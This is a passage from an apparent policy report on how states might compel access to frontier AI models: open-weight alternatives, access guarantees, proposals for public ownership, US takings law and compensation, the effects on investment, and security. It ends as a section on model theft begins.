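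If Epoch AI's estimate applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would have appeared at about the time CERT-In got access to Mythos in November. India still had a reason to negotiate rather than wait for such a model. Defenders wanted Mythos Preview early so that they could repair their software before attackers had an equally good model. An open-weight model gives them no such head start, since attackers can download it on the same day.

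Storing an open-weight model is cheap. Kimi K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, which at one byte each would fit on a single three-terabyte hard drive. Running the model is much harder. Its developer, Moonshot AI, recommends at least 64 connected AI chips. At $25,000 each, roughly the price of an Nvidia H100, the chips would cost $1.6 million, before servers, electricity and staff. Newer chips may cost more.

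One installation of that size would not serve a whole government. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state without existing capacity would need to spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to run such models for government and critical infrastructure. India can afford this, but a small low-income state would probably have to rent computing abroad and so depend on a foreign company again.

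China could restrict its companies' future models, for instance if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests, but it could not delete copies that other states had already downloaded. The United States could also interfere. In July 2026 it was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models, which could affect the American websites and cloud companies that distribute and run them. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta supported open-weight models in a joint statement, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

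Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough computing power to run them, and to practise switching to them. This is good advice even for a state with access to Mythos. But governments would need to replace their copies regularly. If China stopped releasing new weights, a state relying on an old model would fall further behind every month.

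### Access guarantees and shared computing

Since most pressure works too slowly during an emergency, several proposals would settle access beforehand. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate guarantees of access like those they already use for energy and defence supplies. The producing country would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its partners before doing so, exempt certain users and offer a remedy if it broke its promise. National cybersecurity agencies and the operators of essential services could keep access even when a government cut off the public.

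RUSI wants shared standards across the industry. Each developer now sets its own levels of access, and governments make their own demands. RUSI asks who should set these levels, on what published criteria, and what an organisation can do if it is left out. A common standard would make it harder to exclude a state without explanation. Developers could also cite it when a government pressed them for special treatment.

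Techzine reports that the European Commission and ENISA are working on a plan for structured access and a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. This may be more useful in an emergency than a general promise of access, because ENISA missed its opportunity in June while the EU was still arranging safeguards. A health ministry could also prepare by vetting its virologists, agreeing on security rules with several developers and opening accounts before it needed them. CERT-In did something similar when it used its substitute models for what Krishnan called a "dry run".

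The main objection to a guarantee is that the United States might not honour it when it mattered. CEPA, a Washington think tank, concluded from the June order that allies had no meaningful recourse when the US government cut off a model. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier models to GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe was a close ally, but it still paid for its own system, Galileo. Few states can pay for their own frontier AI, which needs enormous new investment every year.

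A guarantee may also come with political conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on cooperation with China in return for American chips and a partnership on AI. India might be able to negotiate milder terms, but a small state would have to accept the terms it was offered. Even a well-drafted agreement could leave out the model a state needs. ENISA's access to Mythos 5, for example, did not include Mythos 5.1. A developer would also be reluctant to promise access to a model it had not yet built or tested.

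Some doubt that guarantees are necessary, since capable open-weight models spread anyway and the June restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that a state locked out for months during rapid progress would suffer real harm, and that governments tend to reuse powers they have tried. Their first point is persuasive for cyberattacks, where a few months' difference in capability may decide whether a defence works. It matters less for routine government work, which an older model can usually do.

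Governments can also pool money for computing centres that run open-weight or licensed models. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Moonshot's minimum for running a copy of Kimi K3 is 64 chips, so one gigafactory could run more than 1,500 copies. India has a supercomputer financed by the United Arab Emirates and built with American chips. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the Indian government also began planning more AI infrastructure under domestic control after the June order.

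Shared centres still depend on imported chips, but another government would find it harder to disable chips already installed than to cut off an online service. Members would need to agree in advance on who goes first, because in an epidemic they could all want the same computers in the same week. For the poorest states, even a share of such a centre may not be the best use of the money. Woodward and Rogoyski think that basic measures, such as installing updates and protecting passwords, would probably give a country with few resources more security than training its own model.

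## Proposals for public ownership, and the compensation owed

A state with a frontier developer inside its borders can go beyond orders and contracts by owning part or all of the company. American politicians and commentators proposed several versions of this in 2026. Most wanted to share AI's profits or restrain its owners, and few had emergencies in mind. Their plans would therefore vary widely in how much they helped the US health department get a developer's unreleased model during an epidemic.

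### Half the stock for the public

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill on 18 June that would give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax of 50% of its shares. Companies that combine AI with other businesses would have to separate the two within 90 days. The shares would go into a fund that paid out 5% of its value each year. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimates that the first payment would be more than $1,000 to everyone in America.

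A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list from Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party. Sanders argues that the companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the wealth and be able to slow the technology down.

Half the votes would let the commission block any shareholder resolution. They would usually let it elect directors too, since the other shareholders rarely all vote. But shareholders cannot order engineers to give virologists access to a model. The commission would have to persuade or replace the board, which could take weeks, and the commission would not answer to the health department. Access might come quickly if the commission had already chosen directors willing to help in an emergency, but the bill gives the government no right to use a model.

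The bill may also be unconstitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* argues that it would take property without compensation, even if Sanders calls it a tax, because one of its main aims is control of the companies. Otherwise, the article says, Congress could take over a house and call it a tax payable in land-use rights. Sanders could reply that Congress has very broad power to tax, but a court would probably notice that this bill takes voting power in the companies, while taxes normally take money.

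Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress. If it does not pass by early January, it will lapse with the current Congress and Sanders will have to introduce it again.

### Smaller stakes by agreement

On 5 June President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that making the public partners "would be a beautiful thing". David Sacks, the former White House adviser, had warned that morning that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Trump's stakes would be voluntary, unlike Sanders's, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had privately pitched the idea of government stakes to officials well before Sanders announced his plan.

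In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the talks "very preliminary". The plan would also have included shares from Google, Meta and Anthropic, but Tom's Hardware reported that none of them had indicated they would take part. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

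The US government already owns 10% of the chipmaker Intel and is its largest shareholder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. It paid for the stake with grant money left over from a Biden-era programme and did not need a new appropriation from Congress.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would bring the government revenue but very few votes. Axios points out that the stake would also give the government a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. That is awkward because the government reviews such releases.

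The government could also ask for a "golden share", which carries veto rights out of proportion to its size. Its golden share in U.S. Steel lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions. SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear whether officials wanted the same from AI companies. A veto might stop a developer from withdrawing a model that hospitals relied on, but it could not make the developer start supplying one. The government could negotiate an emergency access clause as part of an equity deal, or buy one without taking any shares.

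### Nationalising developers that fail

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders call for full public ownership, but only if investors give up on the companies first. They argue that frontier models may never be a good business, because a model costs a great deal to train, loses its value within months and competes with free ones that are nearly as good. Yet many people find the products useful and would miss them.

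Their plan would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, with Congress overseeing it. The part that runs the data centres would become a regulated utility, like a public water or power company. Investors and executives would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil-service pay.

This plan would give the state everything on the ladder of demands, including unreleased models, and buying a failing company would be cheap. But an epidemic could strike before a developer goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy also looks unlikely for Anthropic. Three months after the article appeared, the company sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion.

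### Gradual control without ownership

Other writers expect "soft nationalization", in which the government gains control of the developers without owning them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts this will happen in stages. The government will first make developers report on their models and submit them for testing, then require its permission for some releases. Later it will bring developers into classified work, direct some of their computing and get priority access. It will consider formal seizure only if these steps fail or a crisis intervenes.

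Since that article appeared, officials have delayed or restricted several releases, which fits its second stage fairly well. The article also mentions a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" if artificial superintelligence arrives. The article describes this as contingency planning.

The main reason to expect gradual control is that it is easier than a takeover. A takeover would raise disputes over compensation, governance and intellectual property, and developers are tied into cloud contracts, energy deals and the products of thousands of other companies. The main objection to gradual control is that it tends to grow through improvised responses to successive disputes, without anyone voting on the result.

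| Proposal | What the government would get | Use of a model in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half the shares, their votes and a yearly payout | Indirect, through directors it helped elect |
| Trump's talks | A small stake, perhaps 5% | None, unless the deal adds it |
| Golden share | A veto over listed decisions | Could keep an existing service running |
| Schneier and Sanders | The whole company, if it fails | Full, but only after the takeover |
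| Soft nationalization | Reports, approvals, contracts and priority | Yes, at the later stages |

### The steel seizure case

A court case from the Korean War would be an obstacle for a president who wanted to take over an AI developer immediately. In April 1952 steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents kept running the mills on the government's behalf.

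On 2 June 1952 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that Truman had no power to seize the steel mills. Fighting the Korean War did not give him that power, and no law authorised the seizure. Congress had considered letting presidents use seizures to deal with strikes in 1947 and decided against it.

Judges still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A president's power to seize OpenAI by executive order would be uncertain at best, and at its weakest if Congress had recently rejected a bill to nationalise AI companies.

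Two laws allowed seizures in 1952, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. One was the part of the DPA on requisitioning property, which Congress let expire in 1953. The other, in the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president order "articles or materials" that the armed forces need and take over a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. The Pentagon could argue that a data centre is such a plant and a model such an article, though Congress was plainly thinking of factories. The health department could not use this law to obtain a model for virologists.

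Congress could pass a law allowing the government to seize a model or a developer. The Constitution would then require the government to compensate the owner.

### Trade secrets as property

The duty to pay comes from the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, under which land and shares clearly count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count too, which matters because trade secret law is the main protection for model weights.

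Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its test data to get its pesticides approved. The agency then used that data when it considered competitors' products. For several years in the 1970s, the law had promised to keep such data confidential. The Supreme Court held that using data submitted in those years in this way could be a taking, because Monsanto had relied on the promise. It found no taking for data submitted without such a promise.

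The Court also held that Monsanto could not stop the programme as long as it could claim compensation afterwards. This is probably the most useful part of the ruling for a government that needs to act quickly. If Congress had authorised the health department to copy a model's weights, the developer could not normally use the Takings Clause to prevent it. The department would have the model during the epidemic, even if the dispute over compensation lasted for years.

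It is less certain that copying the weights would be a taking at all. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) explains that courts first ask whether the government has wiped out all the property's economic value. If not, they weigh how much value the owner lost, whether the government upset the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and whether the action resembles an ordinary seizure of property. Publishing the weights would come close to wiping out their value, because a trade secret loses its legal protection once it is public. One judge reasoned this way in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, where a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients.

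A secure government copy is a harder case because the developer keeps the original and can still sell access. The government would argue that the developer had lost very little, but a court would probably order some payment because taking the company's most valuable asset against its will, for government use, closely resembles a seizure.

Musser notes that the government sometimes owes nothing for property it takes in an emergency. In the best-known example, the US Army blew up oil terminals in Manila in 1941 to keep them from the Japanese, and the Supreme Court later refused the owners compensation for the terminals. But the Army had paid for the fuel it used, and a health department running a privately held model is closer to that case, because it would be using the property rather than destroying it.

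The government could reduce the compensation it owes by setting terms in advance. Under *Monsanto*, a developer has a weaker claim to compensation if it hands over information knowing that officials may reuse it. A law on testing frontier models could therefore state that the government may use a submitted model in a declared emergency. Some scholars think this would defeat a later claim. Others argue that the government cannot make a company give up its property rights in exchange for a licence to operate.

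### Why the government-use statute does not reach the weights

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the US government and its contractors can use any patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner cannot get an order to stop the use and can only sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. The government does not have to declare an emergency or negotiate first. Health campaigners had this law in mind when they urged Tommy Thompson to order generic Cipro in 2001.

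Separate parts of the statute cover copyright, plant varieties and the layouts of computer chips. If the health department already had a developer's serving software, the copyright part would let it copy and run the software and pay later.

The statute does not mention trade secrets, so it does not cover the weights. Congress wrote it for rights that the government can infringe without the owner's help. Adding trade secrets to the statute would settle where a developer should sue, but officials would still need a power to make the developer deliver the files, as they would with a compulsory licence.

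Somewhat oddly, weights may have more constitutional protection than patents. Musser points out that a federal appeals court held in 2006 that owners could not bring a constitutional claim when the government infringed their patents. Patent owners therefore depend on section 1498 for compensation, whereas the owner of a secret can rely on the Fifth Amendment itself.

### Two ways to calculate the bill

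Just compensation normally means the market value of what the owner loses, even if the government gains much more. The amount therefore depends heavily on what the government takes.

Suppose the health department compels only remote access, and 5,000 researchers use the model for 100 days. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than an English word. The researchers send in 2 trillion tokens and receive 0.4 trillion in answers. The model has no price because it is unreleased, so the court looks at a similar one. Anthropic listed Claude Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The bill would then be:

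- input: 2,000,000 million tokens × $25 = $50 million
- output: 400,000 million tokens × $125 = $50 million

The total is $100 million, or $200 per researcher per day. That is a small sum for a government in an epidemic. Anthropic committed up to the same amount in free credits to the first users of Mythos Preview. The developer could ask for more if its servers were full and it had to turn away higher-paying customers, or if it had to remove safeguards.

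Now suppose the department takes the weights and a copy leaks. The developer is no longer the only one that can sell its product, and it claims compensation for the fall in its value. If the developer were Anthropic, that fall would be measured from $1.3 trillion, the company's value when its shares closed at $97 on their first day of trading, according to Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*.

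| What the developer claims | Amount | Multiple of the usage bill |
|---|---|---|
| Listed price of the tokens | $100 million | 1 |
| 1% of the company's value | $13 billion | 130 |
| 10% of the company's value | $130 billion | 1,300 |
| The whole company | $1.3 trillion | 13,000 |

The developer would have to show how much the taking itself had cost it. A court would not simply accept the fall in its share price as proof, because share prices move for many reasons, and a model that will be outdated within months is worth much less than the company that can build the next one.

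A 1949 Supreme Court ruling would help a developer that had lost its customers. During the Second World War, the US Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, which had no other plant and had to close its business. The Court ruled that the government owed some compensation for the lost customers as well as rent for the building. Anthropic could use this argument if the government seized its servers. The argument would be weaker if the government only copied the weights, because Anthropic could keep serving its customers.

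Buying the whole company would raise a dispute over which valuation to use. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, valued the company at $1.5 trillion the day before trading began, although the share price was lower then. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) describes that figure as "fully diluted", which means it includes shares that employees and others may receive later. The $1.3 trillion figure apparently leaves out many of these shares. A government that wanted sole ownership would have to settle claims to them too, and including them brings the valuation to about $1.75 trillion at $97 a share.

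Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the government might pay far less than market value. One way to get a discount would be to drive the price down first, for instance by blacklisting the company or restricting its exports. When setting compensation, courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the planned taking, but shareholders would have to prove the connection, which could be hard if officials had given a separate security reason for each measure. Porcaro also expects shareholders to argue for more than the market price, since buyers of whole companies usually pay extra for control.

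### Whether a seized developer would keep working

Even if the US government paid for an AI company, it could not order the company's engineers to keep working there, because the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, also forbids forced labour.

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, describes a hypothetical scenario of how staff might react to growing government pressure. People first stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. A government-ordered retraining job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers then leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on the model's values. Many are already rich, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Reorganisation slows the remaining staff, and the government eventually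 controls a company that has fallen behind.

This is a thought experiment, as nobody has seized a frontier developer. The closest real event was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Those employees had a job offer and wanted him back, so they might behave differently in a national emergency. Some would surely stay to help fight an epidemic. But the episode shows how quickly a developer's staff can organise.

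Staff departures would do less damage if the government only wanted to use a finished model for a few months. A small team can keep a model running, and the government could offer large bonuses to the people it needed most. Training the next model is much harder without the people who built the last one. Schneier and Sanders accept that employees who dislike civil-service pay can go elsewhere, which is reasonable if the whole industry has collapsed but risky if competitors are still hiring.

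The staff may also lose some of this power. As jhallard points out, developers are trying to automate much of their own research. A government could more easily control a company with fifteen executives and a mostly automated laboratory than one that depended on two hundred researchers. On that view, a government could get more by waiting, unless it needed a model within the month.

### China's powers

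China's government has clearer legal authority to requisition private property. The constitution allows this in the public interest and requires the state to pay compensation. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, once the state has ordered a mobilisation, it can requisition civilian facilities, equipment and other materials. Owners must comply, and the state must return the property afterwards where it can. The Emergency Response Law gives local and national authorities a similar power in disasters and epidemics. These laws are better suited to data centres than to copies of model weights, for much the same reason as requisition laws elsewhere, but a Chinese developer would be unwise to resist a requisition on that ground.

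China can also demand help from developers. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical assistance to the police and security agencies. A developer could hardly expect a Chinese court to block such a request the way Judge Lin blocked the wider bans on Anthropic.

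There is little public evidence that China has used these powers to take an AI model. The known cases mostly involve gentler methods. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. ByteDance owns TikTok and has since become a leading AI developer. In 2025 The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, another leading developer, could not travel abroad freely. A US official told Reuters that year that DeepSeek had helped China's military and intelligence services, but said it had done so "willingly". The Cairo Review, however, reports no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work.

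The Cairo Review calls China's approach "state steering". The government directs companies through permits, state contracts, computing and informal instructions, so it seldom needs to seize anything. It also has reason to avoid seizures, because Chinese developers depend on engineers who could lose interest or leave. According to the article, China would probably consider nationalisation only in extreme cases, such as a war over Taiwan or an indispensable company's refusal to follow instructions, and even then would probably try tighter licences and compulsory access first.

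Publishing a model's weights also reduces the need for compulsion. Many of China's best models are open-weight, so a Chinese ministry can download them like anyone else. It would need its legal powers mainly to obtain models that developers had not released, or chips to run models on.

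## Would compelled access reduce investment in AI?

A state can compel access to a model only after investors have paid to build it. They invest long before the model earns money, and they may invest less if they expect governments to take part of the earnings. Drug companies have made the same argument against compulsory licences for decades, so economists have been able to test it by studying what patent owners did after governments overrode their rights.

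### The incentive argument and the reply to it

An investor will fund a new model if she expects it to earn more than it costs. If she thinks a state may take or use the model without paying full value, she expects a lower return. Some projects that were barely worth funding then go unfunded, and developers build fewer models.

Compelled access would discourage investment only if investors expect it and expect to lose money from it. An order that nobody foresaw cannot have discouraged investment in the model it covers, although it may discourage investment in later models. If investors are confident that the state will pay full value for whatever it takes, their expected returns don't fall.

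In *Tracking Global Compulsory Licensing Trends in Biopharmaceuticals*, Kersten and Sharma argue that payment does not entirely solve the problem, because even an owner who receives royalties has less certain returns if governments may override its rights in a future crisis. This uncertainty can affect where a company invests and whether it shares technology with local partners. They cite Mexico, which strengthened its compulsory licensing law in 2020 but has yet to issue a licence, partly because of its close ties to multinational drug companies. Mexico's caution is evidence of what governments fear, but investors might react less strongly than governments expect.

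Supporters of compelled access reply that it would be rare, paid and limited, so it would change expected returns very little. It might even increase innovation, because other companies could build on technology its owner had kept private.

Whether compelled access would reduce investment depends largely on how much the state pays. In *Questioning the Frequency and Wisdom of Compulsory Licensing*, Epstein and Kieff (2011) criticise using compulsory licences to supply cheap drugs. They point out that American law allows these licences in several situations, including antitrust settlements, but never to push the payment down to the cost of making one more unit. They would prefer governments to buy drugs from the manufacturer at a negotiated price. By that standard, a state that paid a developer's list price for a few months of remote access would do much less harm than one that offered the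 0.5% royalty Thailand set for HIV drugs.

### A simple model of the expected loss

Three numbers give a rough idea of how much investors would lose:

**share of expected returns lost = chance of compulsion × share of revenue affected × share left uncompensated**

"Returns" here means what an AI model earns over its commercial life, minus the cost of running it but not the cost of building it. The "chance of compulsion" is the chance that a state compels access to the model during that same period. The percentages below are illustrative because nobody knows the true ones.

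| Case | Chance of compulsion | Revenue affected | Left uncompensated | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary use | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Loss of the weights | 10% | 100% | 80% | 8% |
| Loss of the weights, better paid | 10% | 100% | 20% | 2% |

In the first case, a state temporarily compels remote access. The developer has to turn away some paying customers, and the state compensates it for half of its loss. In the second, the state takes a copy of the weights, the copy leaks, and the developer recovers only a fifth of its loss.

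Suppose a developer expects a model to return $20 billion. The risk of temporary use lowers that figure by $300 million, and the risk of losing the weights lowers it by $1.6 billion. If the model costs $12 billion to build, the developer should go ahead in either case. If it costs $19 billion, it is still worth building under the first risk, which leaves an expected return of $19.7 billion, but not under the second, which leaves $18.4 billion. The effect on total investment therefore depends on how many projects are close to breaking even, which outsiders can't see.

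Because the three numbers are multiplied together, a government can offset a high value of one by lowering another. In the last row of the table, the state still takes the weights but pays for 80% of the damage, and the expected loss is only slightly higher than for temporary use. But investors would have to believe that the state would pay, and the law on compensation for a copied model is unsettled.

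### German chemical companies after the First World War

The best evidence comes from the First World War, an extreme case in which the US government confiscated the American patents of German companies and other enemy owners. The Chemical Foundation then licensed many of the chemical patents to American companies, mostly between 1919 and 1922. It charged less than the market rate and collected the royalties itself.

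Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, studied how this affected American inventors. They sorted 128,953 US patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow fields of chemistry. American companies had taken at least one licence in 336 of these fields. Moser and Voena compared the change in patenting in those fields with the change in the rest, which accounted for anything that affected all of chemistry, such as tariffs or better schools. American inventors' patenting rose by about 20% more in the fields with licences. French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no such increase, so the cause was probably not a general surge of interest in those fields.

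The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, because American chemists first had to learn what the patents left out. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from confiscated German patents and failed. Compulsory licences do spread innovation, but much too late to help in the emergency that prompted them.

*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) uses 79,591 chemical patents issued in Germany to test whether the incentive argument holds for patent owners. After German inventors lost their American patents, they patented more in the fields where Americans had taken licences, the opposite of what we would expect if the loss had discouraged them. Before the end of the First World War they had applied for an average of 10.77 patents a year in each of these fields. Afterwards they applied for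 2.97 more a year than the trend in other fields would predict, an increase of 28%.

Some of the extra patents may have been trivial, filed to obstruct competitors. German patent owners had to pay a rising annual fee to keep a patent in force, so Baten and colleagues repeated the comparison with patents that owners had thought worth renewing for at least five years. The increase was still 17%. The 50 German companies that had lost patents to licensing also increased their patenting in the affected fields more than other German companies. The rise was greatest where there had been little competition, which suggests these companies were trying to stay ahead of new rivals.

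Patenting did not rise in every field. In azo dyes, the field with the most licences, German patent applications fell from about 29 a year to 24. The industry had too much capacity for dyes after the war, which may explain the fall without any loss of incentive. Demand for war-related chemicals had also collapsed in other fields that American companies favoured. Adjusting for how American companies chose their licences raised the estimated increase from 2.97 patents a year to 4.05.

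These results count against the claim that compulsory licensing always discourages the owner. But the method compares some fields of chemistry with others. If the confiscation had made investors nervous about German chemistry as a whole, patenting would have fallen in both groups and the comparison would have missed the decline, which is an important limitation here. The owners also kept their patents in Germany, whereas a developer whose weights leak loses control of them everywhere.

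Moser and Voena note that German companies quickly resumed patenting in the United States. They suggest that the harm to incentives may be limited when licensing is a one-off response to an emergency, but say it would take more data to be sure.

### Bell, Xerox and the drug companies

Later American cases involved companies that the government accused of abusing a monopoly. In 1956 the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephone network, settled an antitrust suit by licensing all its existing patents free of charge. These 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all US patents then in force, covered telephone equipment and other inventions such as the transistor.

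*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) counted how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. Citations rose by 17% over the next five years. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the rise. Their citations increased by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies.

All of the gain came from outside the telephone equipment industry. Bell's local companies refused to connect telephones that Bell's own factory had not made, so competitors could use Bell's patents but had few customers. Rivals allowed to use a frontier developer's patents might likewise gain little if they could not get enough chips or reach the developer's customers.

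Bell did less work building on its old patents after the settlement, though the drop was smaller than the gain elsewhere. The case is a poor test of the incentive argument because regulators allowed Bell a set rate of return, which protected it from much of the loss. The settlement also barred Bell from other industries, which gave it a separate reason to change its research. Watzinger and colleagues say the case measures the effect of competition rather than of weaker incentives.

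Xerox had no such regulated income. It held close to 95% of the copier market when the government sued it in 1972, and in 1975 it agreed to license all its copier patents. According to ProMarket, each competitor got its first three licences free, and Xerox could charge no more than 1.5% of the competitor's revenue for the rest. Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, found that other companies then patented more in the licensed technologies, mainly because of Japanese manufacturers. The gain came within the monopolist's own industry, unlike in the Bell case. *How Compulsory Licensing Shaped Innovation in the Xerox Case*, published by CRA, the consultancy where Mamrak works, concludes that licensing helps when patents are the main barrier and newcomers are ready to use the technology. American shareholders might view the outcome less favourably, since much of the benefit went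 to foreign competitors.

The argument that compelled access reduces investment applies more directly to drug companies, because they depend heavily on patents to recover their research costs. After six compulsory licences on drug patents in the 1980s and 1990s, the affected companies showed no uniform decline in patenting or other inventive activity. Six cases are too few to rule out harm, particularly from a licence that a company expects when deciding what to research.

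These studies measured what happened after owners had to license their patents, but did not isolate the effect of having to reveal secrets. A patent is already public, and its owner can exclude others again if the licence ends before the patent does. The evidence is therefore more reassuring about temporary use of an AI model than about taking its weights.

### What the simple model leaves out

The formula treats the chance of compulsion as fixed, but investors would revise it after every order. If they raised their estimate from 10% to 40% after one seizure, the expected loss from giving up the weights would rise from 8% to 32%. A government that used the power once and then not again for twenty years would deter much less investment than one that used it on each new model.

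An average can also hide political targeting. Suppose the government dislikes one of ten developers, and that company faces a 55% chance of losing its weights while the others face 5% each. The average is still 10%, but at the compensation assumed above, the disliked company expects to lose 44% of its returns and its competitors 4%. Investors would probably move their money to the competitors, so total spending on AI might barely change. Developers would learn to avoid annoying officials, which could make them less willing to refuse dangerous uses of their models.

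Compelled access could also reduce what developers tell the state. The health ministry can ask for an unreleased model only if it knows the model exists. Developers now tell governments much voluntarily, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when their models found weaknesses in encryption. If such a disclosure might lead to a seizure, a developer has a reason to test less thoroughly, describe its results vaguely or say nothing until it has to. Investment figures would not show this loss of information, but it could leave the state worse prepared for the next emergency.

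The formula also oversimplifies the revenue at stake. Leaked weights could help competitors catch up with the developer's next model, so the damage may exceed what the first model would have earned. In the other direction, the formula omits the value of what other people build with the access they gain.

### How AI investment differs from drug investment

A drug company spends heavily on research for a decade or more, then sells the drug under patent for years. By the time a government considers compulsory licensing, the company has already spent most of the research money. A frontier AI developer has to keep raising money because each model needs a more capable successor soon after its release. If a state seizes a model, investors can respond within months by declining to fund the next one. Compelled access could therefore reduce investment sooner in AI than in medicine, and a state that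 also wants access in the next emergency has more reason to take that risk seriously.

Open-weight models catch up within months, so each model has a short commercial life, which also limits what its developer can lose. If a model earns its revenue evenly over six months and the state takes the weights after three, only half the revenue is still to come, and the expected loss in the second case above falls from 8% to 4%. The owner of a drug with ten years left on its patent has much more to lose.

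Governments buy both medicines and AI, so they can also pay for access through purchasing contracts. A state could offer a developer a long contract in return for emergency access, and for investors the steady income might outweigh the small risk of an order. However, the US government can also delay a developer's releases and bar it from military contracts. Investors have to consider how officials might use all these powers together, so a fair compensation clause in one law may not reassure them much.

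### How investors and customers reacted in 2026

The studies of the German companies followed patents for more than a decade, so it is too early for a similar study of the American interventions of 2026. Those interventions also restricted or punished Anthropic rather than compelling it to supply a model. But they showed investors that the government was willing to act against a leading developer with little warning.

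Anthropic later priced its public share sale above its planned range, and the shares rose 17% on their first day. Buyers knew about the blacklisting and the June order but evidently still thought the business was worth owning.

Investors might have paid more if none of this had happened. The first-day rise was more than twice the 8% discount that the simple model gives for the loss of the weights, so other influences on the share price could easily hide a discount of that size. The sale therefore rules out a collapse in investment but not a modest reduction.

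Not all investors oppose sharing. Liu describes how activist shareholders pressed Pfizer over access to its COVID-19 medicines, and thinks such pressure may help persuade companies to license medicines voluntarily. Shareholders in an AI developer might likewise prefer a negotiated emergency agreement to a public fight with the government.

Customers reacted more visibly. Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business, and one customer sued over the June order even though it lasted less than three weeks. The longer-term cost could be higher, because some buyers, including the Indian government, began to see the supply of American models as unreliable. If other governments do the same, American developers will lose some future sales even if Washington never issues another such order.

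## Would compelled access make models less secure?

A government can compensate investors for losses from compelled access, but it cannot retrieve a dangerous model that has leaked. This makes an order to hand over model weights different from a compulsory drug licence. When a drug licence ends, the factory has to stop production and patients soon use up the remaining tablets. Anyone with a copy of the weights can make more copies, which will work just as well after the emergency. A court can order officials to delete the files, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

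The added risk depends mostly on whether the weights leave the developer's servers and whether the state has the safeguards removed.

### What a thief would get

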